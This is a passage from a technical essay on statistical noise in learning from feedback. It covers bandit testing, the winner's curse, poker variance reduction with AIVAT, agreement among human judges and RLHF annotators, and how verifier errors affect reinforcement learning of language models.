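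These averages may not describe the cars now on the road. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Koopman similarly warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. An improving learner can't avoid this problem, because its policy will have changed many times by the time it has driven the 11 billion miles needed to confirm a 20% improvement.

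The averages also depend on where the cars drive. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on ordinary streets and excludes freeways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, although Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The low crash rate on city streets is poor evidence of how safely the cars handle freeway construction closures.

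### Choosing among many policies

A learner often has more than two policies to compare. In best-arm identification, it tries the arms of a bandit until it can name the best one with a chosen level of confidence. Unlike regret, this criterion ignores reward lost during testing.

By the sample-size rule, ruling out an arm that pays $\Delta_a$ less than the best one takes a number of trials proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta_a^2$. The total for all the arms is then roughly proportional to

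$$\sum_a \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta_a^2}$$

where the best arm counts as if its gap were the same as its closest rival's, because the learner has to measure both equally well.

Near-ties dominate this sum. Suppose a company tests ten designs for a web page. One is the best, another is 0.05 standard deviations behind it, and the other eight are 0.5 behind. Each of the eight adds 4 to the sum, or 32 in total, while the top two add 400 each. Those two designs therefore take 96% of the trials. If the company gave all ten designs as many trials as the top two, the sum would be 4,000 rather than 832. To save those trials, it has to drop the weak designs early, which takes more than one round of testing.

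Extra confidence requires far fewer additional trials than extra precision. In *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), the average number of trials is proportional to $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is a small chance of naming the wrong arm. Reducing this chance from 5% to 0.25% only doubles the trials, whereas halving every gap quadruples them. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) proves a tight lower bound on the number of trials and gives an algorithm that reaches it as $p$ approaches zero. The algorithm estimates the ideal share of trials for each arm and adjusts its choices to match.

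A learner may not need to tell two nearly equal designs apart, since picking the slightly worse one loses little. If the company in the example accepts any design within 0.1 standard deviations of the best, the sum falls from 832 to about 232. But small differences can add up over a long series of improvements. Fifty successive gains of 1% make a product 64% better, and a team needs to be able to detect a 1% gain to know which of its changes to keep.

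### The winner's curse

Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest one probably belongs to a candidate that was lucky. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point. The highest score will be 2.5 points too high on average, and with 1,000 candidates it will be 3.2 points too high.

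Picking the top scorer can still be worthwhile when the candidates differ in true quality. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer of 100 will score about 3.5 points above the average but will truly be about 1.8 points better. The other half of its lead is luck, which will disappear in a retest. The usual remedy is to retest the leading candidates and judge them only on the new results.

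Paying attention only to significant results has the same effect. Lewis and Rao point out that when a low-power test detects an effect, it tends to overestimate its size. In their typical campaign, an experiment with 100,000 people per group has a standard error of about $0.34 in sales per person. At their one-sided threshold of 1.65 standard errors, the measured effect has to exceed $0.55 to count as significant. The true effect is $0.35, so every significant positive result would overstate it by more than half.

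### Poker and the AIVAT estimator

Poker gives quick and exact feedback, but it can take very many hands to show which of two players is better. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet used as a unit). Professionals consider this margin huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

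In their own simulations of this form of poker, the standard deviation was about 26 chips per hand, or 13 big blinds. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the learner compares a single average with zero and needs about $8\sigma^2/\delta^2$ hands to detect an average margin of $\delta$ per hand. Detecting a margin of nine big blinds per 100 hands takes about 167,000 hands. Two strong players might differ by only two big blinds per 100 hands, which would take about 3.4 million hands to detect, or about 300 days of play at the pace of the Claudico match.

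Burch and colleagues developed an estimator called AIVAT that removes much of the luck from each result. After a hand, it estimates how much every possible outcome of each random event, such as the deal of a card, would have been worth. It then subtracts the amount by which the actual outcome beat the average. If a player receives a pair of aces worth three chips more than an average hand, the estimator subtracts three chips from the player's result.

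Good poker players also choose some of their actions at random so that opponents can't predict them. AIVAT can correct for the luck in these choices if it has the exact probabilities of at least one player's actions, which a program can supply but a person can't. It also uses those probabilities to average over all the private cards the program could have held, weighting each possible hand by how likely it was given the betting.

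The method is fair even if its value estimates are inaccurate, though better estimates remove more of the noise. Each correction subtracts the average over all possible outcomes, so the corrections average zero over many hands and neither player gains an advantage.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 |
| Correcting for the deal | 21.3 |
| Also averaging over private cards and some final actions | 16.1 |
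| AIVAT | 8.1 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third and the number of hands needed to about a tenth. The 3.4 million hands in the example above would fall to about 330,000. In a much smaller poker game, where the value estimates were nearly perfect, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation.

DeepStack, a later program, beat professional players by a statistically significant margin over 44,000 hands (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*). *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) lists DeepStack's evaluation among the main applications of this family of estimators. Another application was a match in which the program Pluribus lost chips overall against five human opponents at a time. After AIVAT's corrections, the results showed that Pluribus was the stronger player.

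### Ways to reduce noise in experiments

AIVAT relies on detailed knowledge of the rules of poker, but similar methods work in other domains. Each reduces the number of trials needed only under certain conditions.

Paired trials test both policies on the same cases, so cases that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise to the comparison. If each policy's results have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two results for each case have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the number of cases needed by a factor of ten compared with independent samples. Suppose one language model answers 70% of questions correctly and another 72%. If each gets its own random sample, detecting the difference takes about 8,100 questions per model. If both answer the same questions and exactly one is right on 10% of them, about 2,000 questions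 are enough.

Pairing assumes that the first trial doesn't affect the second. A doctor can't cure a patient's infection with one antibiotic and then test another on the same infection. GRPO does something similar to pairing when it compares several answers to the same question.

In a simulator, experimenters can also expose both policies to the same random events, a method called common random numbers. For example, they can send two driving programs through the same simulated traffic by starting the random number generator from the same value. Poker organisers can do something similar by dealing the same cards twice, with the players swapping seats. The method works only if the same random numbers control the same events in both runs. If one car takes a different road and the simulator then uses the next number for a pedestrian instead of a lorry, the runs may soon have little in common.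 A learner that trains on only a few fixed random sequences may also learn their peculiarities, which introduces bias.

Covariate adjustment uses something already known about each case to predict its result. It is closely related to the control variates behind AIVAT, which Kim and Sandholm write as

$$\hat v = v - c\,(w - \omega)$$

where $v$ is the result, $w$ is a related quantity, $\omega$ is its known average and $c$ is a constant. With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1 - \rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $v$ and $w$. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the trials, but a correlation of 0.5 saves only 25%. Lewis and Rao adjusted for characteristics such as past sales where they had them, and their median confidence interval for the return on advertising was still about 100 percentage points wide.

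The treatment must not affect the quantity used for the adjustment. A shop can adjust for how much customers spent before a campaign. But if it adjusts for how often they visited afterwards, it may subtract part of the effect it wants to measure.

The experimenter also has to choose the adjustment before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed why, using 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match. They fitted the value estimates to the same hands they were evaluating, to minimize the variance. The adjusted results then showed all 14 players winning more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By choosing the estimates differently, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost.

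Sequential stopping ends an experiment as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A classic example is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses after every trial and stops when the ratio crosses a limit. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it needs about 40% fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials if the difference is as large as expected, and nearly 60% fewer if there is no difference.

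These savings require limits designed for repeated checks. If an experimenter applies the ordinary 5% threshold ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Trials that stop early because the observed effect is large also tend to overestimate the true effect, for the same reason as in the winner's curse.

Sequential stopping also depends on latency, because results have to arrive while there are still trials to cancel. If a drug trial enrols all its patients within six months and measures survival after five years, every patient will have started treatment long before the first five-year results come in.

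## Disagreement between human judges as a limit on learning

A reader can judge a short story in a few minutes and at little cost, but a second reader may reach the opposite verdict. Asking more readers makes their average verdict more certain, as playing more hands makes a poker player's average result more certain. Whether that average is a useful target depends on why the readers disagreed.

### Severity, taste and inconsistency

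In their 2021 book on errors of judgment, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise, all of which can occur when several readers score stories out of ten. Level noise is a difference in severity, as when one reader gives every story two points less than the others do. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges react to particular cases, as when one reader loves ornate prose and another can't stand it. Occasion noise is one judge's inconsistency, as when a reader gives the same story a seven on Monday and a five on Friday.

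Experts show the same differences. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies the book's ideas to cancer doctors, who outline a tumour on a scan before treating it with radiation. One doctor may consistently draw larger outlines than another, which is level noise. The article gives equations for the total error, which combine to

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

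where occasion noise counts as part of pattern noise. Averaging reduces some of these errors, depending on whose scores go into the average.

| Source of error | Averaging one judge's repeated scores | Averaging many judges' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Stays | Shrinks |
| Pattern noise from stable tastes | Stays | Shrinks |
| Occasion noise | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Bias that all the judges share | Stays | Stays |

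A reader's consistent dislike of ornate prose is a bias for a learner who has only that reader, but it is noise for a learner who hears from many. Asking readers which of two stories is better removes level noise, the variation in how strict readers are overall, because a strict reader is equally strict with both stories.

Judges may also disagree because the question has no clear answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. More annotators would show how people split over such a sentence but would not resolve the ambiguity.

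### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement, the simplest measure of agreement between judges, is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, although each comparison took over an hour on average.

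Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 71% sounds better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If chance gives 50%, an agreement of 71% gives a kappa of 0.42. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. The annotators may have been excellent, but the sample had almost no bad items to test them on. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining where the disagreements fall.

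For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the things being judged, such as stories. An ICC of 0.3 for a single judge means that 30% of the variance comes from differences between the stories and 70% from differences between judges and changes in their moods.

The ICC depends on how much the stories differ as well as on how closely the judges agree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders, with scores from 1 to 7. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were on average 0.54 points from the mean for the same application, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Yet Dam had the lower ICC (0.18 against 0.26) because its scores varied much less overall.

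### How many judges are enough

Averaging the scores of $k$ independent judges keeps the variance that comes from the stories and divides the rest by $k$. If one judge's reliability is $r$, the reliability of the average is

$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when the scores of several judges are averaged. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.3, a panel of three reaches 0.56, a panel of five 0.68 and a panel of ten 0.81, so the first few extra judges help most.

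Researchers commonly treat an ICC of 0.75 as good reliability. At the Norwegian funders, the ICC for a single reviewer was between 0.18 and 0.29, and Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. The funders had three to five per application on average.

A funder needs a reliable score for each application because it has to decide on each one. A learner comparing two writing policies needs only a reliable average for each, so it can use fewer judges per story. Suppose it collects 1,000 verdicts on one policy's stories and a single judge's reliability is 0.3. If each verdict comes from a different reader and concerns a different story, the average has less than half the variance it would have with five readers for each of 200 stories, because each additional verdict averages out differences between stories as well as between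 readers. If stories are expensive to produce, using several readers per story may still be better.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, the organisers Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, and the 2021 organisers did the same on a larger scale. The table combines figures from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), with kappas calculated from their results.

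| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on only 35%, because most papers are rejected. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process with other reviewers.

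The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Raising the standard for acceptance would therefore make decisions more arbitrary. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers with split decisions, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, defended their own committee's decision in 45%, and sided with the other committee in only 7%.

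Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts. Quality that all reviewers recognised accounted for 1.28 (in squared points on a ten-point scale), differences in severity for 0.24, and each reviewer's own opinion of the paper for 1.27. The last part combines pattern and occasion noise, which they couldn't separate without having reviewers score the same paper twice. Organisers can correct for severity by comparing each reviewer's scores across papers, but about half of the remaining variance is personal opinion.

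Agreement alone doesn't make decisions correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both chose the papers with the most references. They also compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. There was no significant correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. However, the result for accepted papers is hard to interpret because their scores covered a narrower range, which reduces any correlation.

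### Annotators who train language models

Developers of language models pay people, called annotators, to compare or score the models' answers. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and use its scores as rewards. High agreement can result from how developers select annotators and ratings. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public set of ratings, up to five people rated each answer, and the developers kept the three ratings that agreed most. This and other quality checks raised kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness. Dropping outliers removes careless ratings, but may also remove a minority's honest opinion.

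Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons. Both projects used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, so these figures aren't comparable with the kappa of 0.42 calculated above for *GDPval*.

Judges agree much more often when the questions are narrower. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing professional work, people decide whether a result meets each specific criterion on a list. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and an automated rater matched them 96.2% of the time. Two accountants may agree on whether a report includes last year's figures and still disagree about which of two reports is better. A checklist makes verdicts more consistent because it settles in advance what counts, but it can leave out something important.

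Few datasets show how often annotators agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the overall rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 57% and 78%, but the result suggests that a good deal of the disagreement between people comes from occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments from one time to another.

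Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent annotators' errors lean in one direction, so averaging many ratings does not cancel them out as it would random errors. When they excluded the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They compare some of these ratings to the answers people give in opinion surveys when they have no opinion.

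### Expert and lay readers of fiction

Agreement about creative writing depends heavily on who reads it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 graduates of creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compare pairs of short passages in the style of well-known authors, one by a trained writer and the other by an AI model. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, agreement on which passage was better written had a kappa of 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers agreed about 54% of the time.

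The experts strongly favoured the human passages, while the general readers favoured the AI's. A related study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), found that when judges explained their choices, lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and experts tended to reason in similar ways to one another. A learner trained on general readers' verdicts would therefore learn a different style from one trained on experts' verdicts, and more verdicts from either group wouldn't remove that difference. However, after Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages.

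Choosing judges for their expertise doesn't always make them agree more. In the Norwegian grant data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, contrary to what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted.

Benchmarks of creative writing test how well models predict human preferences. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with human verdicts. The best general-purpose model matched the verdicts 73% of the time, and reward models trained on other pairs from the site did so 78% of the time. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) removed pairs in which one text had objective faults, such as grammatical errors. On the remaining pairs, standard reward models scored 52.7%, barely better than chance, while models that wrote out their reasoning before judging scored 81.8%. Standard reward models may therefore succeed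 on other tests partly by spotting errors.

How researchers choose the pairs also affects these scores. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the second benchmark used 11 professional evaluators with eight hours of training. It kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a 0-to-3 scale. This removes many close calls, on which even a perfect predictor would often disagree with a given reader.

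### Whether disagreement is a ceiling

Researchers often describe agreement between people as a ceiling on how well a machine can do. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of whether tweets are positive or negative, hypothesized that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a program's performance. *MKA* still uses the phrase "inter-human agreement ceiling".

Suppose two judges agree on 70% of pairs of texts, and every judge picks the better text with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

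$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.7$$

which gives $p \approx 0.82$. A program that always picks the better text would match any one judge about 82% of the time. It would therefore exceed the agreement between judges by 12 percentage points, but no program could get above 82% on this test, however good it was.

The limit is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs. For example, all judges might agree on 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two judges would again agree 70% of the time, but a perfect predictor of the majority would also match a single judge only 70% of the time. So when two judges agree 70% of the time, the limit can be anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on how the disagreement is spread.

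Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this idea in simulations. Two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had a number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator was to choose the first class. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The annotators had a kappa of only 0.16 with each other, but a simple model trained on their labels had a kappa of 0.35 with them. The model had learned which class was more likely for each number and always predicted that class, whereas each annotator's labels included random errors.

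The model also did better when one annotator was more inclined than the other to choose the first class, because it learned a compromise between them. It could do worse than the annotators when they relied on information it didn't have. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems agreeing with annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other.

The ceiling therefore comes from the test. In the example with $p = 0.82$, each judge picks the better text 82% of the time, but a learner trained on thousands of their verdicts could come close to 100%. Researchers can see more of this skill if they compare the learner with a panel's majority verdict. A learner that always picked the better text would match the majority of three judges 91% of the time and the majority of five 95% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves, under its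 assumptions, that a program's accuracy on such pooled labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. Pooling verdicts doesn't help if the judges share a bias, because a learner that predicts their consensus perfectly will share it too.

### When there is no single target

The example with $p = 0.82$ assumes that one text really is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that when annotators disagreed about language models' answers, they often wanted different things. Some preferred longer answers or a different layout, and others disagreed about when a model should refuse a request. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) had a model judge each piece of creative writing seven times to average out random variation, but acknowledges that averaging can't remove disagreement when the order of quality is itself unclear.

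Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. A common type of reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts that people will choose A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a reward model trained to predict their votes scores the short answer 0.41 higher. A language model trained only to maximise this score then writes short answers every time, so 40% of users get the kind they like less. Collecting a million more votes would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not change this outcome.

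The reward model would learn the same scores whether 60% of users firmly preferred the short answer and the rest firmly preferred the long one, or every user was nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time. Always giving short answers would do little harm in the second case. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two cases, because users with firm preferences would repeat their choice every time, while nearly indifferent users would do so only 52% of the time. Most preference datasets can't be used to tell these cases apart if they record only one verdict per person for each pair.

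A distributional reward model predicts how people's judgments of an answer will vary, instead of predicting a single score. When the model predicts disagreement, a system can ask the user what they want or offer both versions. But the prediction doesn't determine whose preference should prevail when everyone has to use the same answer, such as the wording of a public notice.

A personalised reward model instead predicts what a particular user will prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave its model access to facts and preferences from users' earlier conversations. When people it hadn't trained on had a strong preference, the model predicted their choice 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.8% for general reward models. This is close to how often people repeated their own strong preferences, which was 74%, although that figure comes from only ten people. Part of the gain may come from training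 on this kind of comparison, since the general reward models were also given the users' information.

Learning one person's tastes from scratch is harder, because a single user gives few verdicts and the number needed grows as the differences get smaller. Ghafouri and colleagues add that developers should first check whether a user has stable preferences to learn. They also warn that annotators may disagree only because they understand the question differently. For example, they may take a "helpful" answer to mean one that is informative, emotionally supportive, or possible to act on. In that case, rewriting the question may remove more disagreement than a larger panel or a personal model.

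## Verifiability: what a check certifies and what happens when it errs

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof and get the same result each time, while readers may never agree on which of two stories is better. Most checks fall between these two cases, and even the strictest certifies something narrower than the goal. Errors in a check can slow a learner down or teach it the wrong thing, depending on the kind of error.

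### What different checks certify

The table runs roughly from the firmest kind of check to none at all.

| Check | What a pass certifies | What can pass and still miss the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A proof of a statement that doesn't express the intended problem |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | A program that fails on other inputs |
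| Answer key | The final answer matches the key | A lucky guess, or a match with a wrong key |
| Physical measurement | One quantity had a certain value under the test conditions | A battery that works at 20 °C and fails in frost |
| Expert judgement | An expert approved the work | A persuasive report with an error the expert missed |
| No accepted check | Some stand-in, such as popularity, scored well | A popular essay with a bad argument |

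A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, but not that the formal statement says what its writer meant. If a mathematician means to ask about odd primes but types "every even prime greater than 2", the statement is trivially true whatever it goes on to say, because no such number exists. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a search for faults of this kind in five widely used sets of Lean problems. The programs used in the search flagged 4,833 possible defects and mechanically confirmed 398 of them, including false statements and statements that apply to no cases. Such defects can make a model's score too high or too low.

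Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that different checks tend to err in different directions. Test suites often accept incorrect programs. When researchers wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. In another study, an automated attacker found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults.

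Simple programs that compare answers with a key usually err by rejecting right answers, because they may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that such programs accepted were right, but they rejected 7% to 14% of right answers. In general science, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. A matching answer can also come from faulty reasoning. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model that read the reasoning agreed with the answer check on only 85% to 90% of solutions, and it rejected some that the check had accepted.

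Physical measurements are objective, but each covers one quantity under one set of conditions, and that quantity may not represent the goal. A later section discusses this problem in medicine.

A language model used in place of an expert judge tends to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based check accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. People's judgments also vary, as the previous section described.

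If there is no accepted check, trainers have to reward a stand-in. Experiments in mathematics show the danger because researchers can compare the stand-in with the correct answers. In one run that rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising.

### Easy to check, hard to check

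Checking a solution can take much less work than finding it, about the same, or much more. Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, since the obvious check is to add them again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to invent but years to test.

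Preparation can move a task along this scale, as unit tests do for code and answer keys do for competition problems. Someone still has to do the hard work, but only once. If writing tests for a programming problem takes five hours, and each run of the tests replaces 20 minutes of reading code, 15 attempts are enough to recover the time spent writing them. A model in training may make 64 attempts at the problem in a single round. Preparation helps less with some tasks, such as Wei's example of naming a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players would confirm many answers, but a name that isn't on the list would still take some research.

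Faster checking can also be weaker checking, because a person reading code may notice a fault that nobody thought to test for.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Let $\delta_{FP}$ be the share of wrong outputs it accepts and $\delta_{FN}$ the share of right outputs it rejects. A standard summary of the two, known as Youden's index, is

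$$J = 1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}$$

Suppose a test suite accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, and a pass earns a reward of 1. A correct program then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, $J$, is 0.7. GRPO compares each program's reward with its group's average, so the 0.2 that wrong programs earn cancels out, and the model learns only from the difference.

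Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training when errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong. In their simplified model of GRPO, $p$ changes over time at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. The table gives the speed of learning at the point where half of the answers are right.

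| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Speed compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.2 | −0.20 (the model gets worse) |

The slowdown grows as the model improves. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, so ten times as much training cuts it about a hundredfold. With random false negatives, the same extra training cuts it only about tenfold, because by then most of the answers the verifier rejects are correct.

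Rad and colleagues concluded that, as long as $J$ is positive, random errors change how fast a model learns but not the performance it eventually reaches. In their test, a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python became more accurate when $J$ was above zero and less accurate when $J$ was below zero, as predicted. But real training runs are finite, so slower learning leaves the model less accurate when training stops. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a $J$ of 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with accurate rewards.

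Trainers who know both error rates can undo the errors' average effect by replacing each reward $r$ with $(r - \delta_{FP})/J$. In the example above, a pass then counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29, so right programs average 1 and wrong ones 0. The rescaling also magnifies random variation, especially when $J$ is close to zero. *Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects rewards using estimated error rates and reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

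### How much random error a model can tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set, so that only wrong answers to those questions earned a reward. Although this left $J$ at only 0.2, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. When 50% were flipped, which makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing. The theory fits these results, but it doesn't explain why a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of questions had flipped rewards.

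The Qwen result may overstate how well models in general tolerate bad rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 with completely random rewards, for which $J$ is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with accurate rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse.

Qwen may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond what the model could already do. Researchers still disagree about the cause. A model's mathematical background also seems to matter, since *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found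 that further pretraining on mathematics made Llama respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems, using different verifiers for the rewards. The table gives each run's best average score on 90 other problems, measured with the accurate unit tests.

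| Source of the rewards | Best score |
|---|---|
| Accurate unit tests | 0.900 |
| Tests, with all results flipped for 10% of questions | 0.891 |
| Tests, with all results flipped for 10% of answers | 0.864 |
| Tests, with 10% of single results flipped | 0.854 |
| A language model with 30 billion parameters as judge | 0.871 |
| A language model with 4 billion parameters as judge | 0.704 |
| No training | 0.487 |

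Flipping every result for a question exactly reverses that question's update. If this happens for 10% of questions, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its normal size, which is again $J$. Flipping the results of single answers has the same $J$ but seems to do more damage, probably because it changes which answers in a group look best. Those two rows come from only two runs each.

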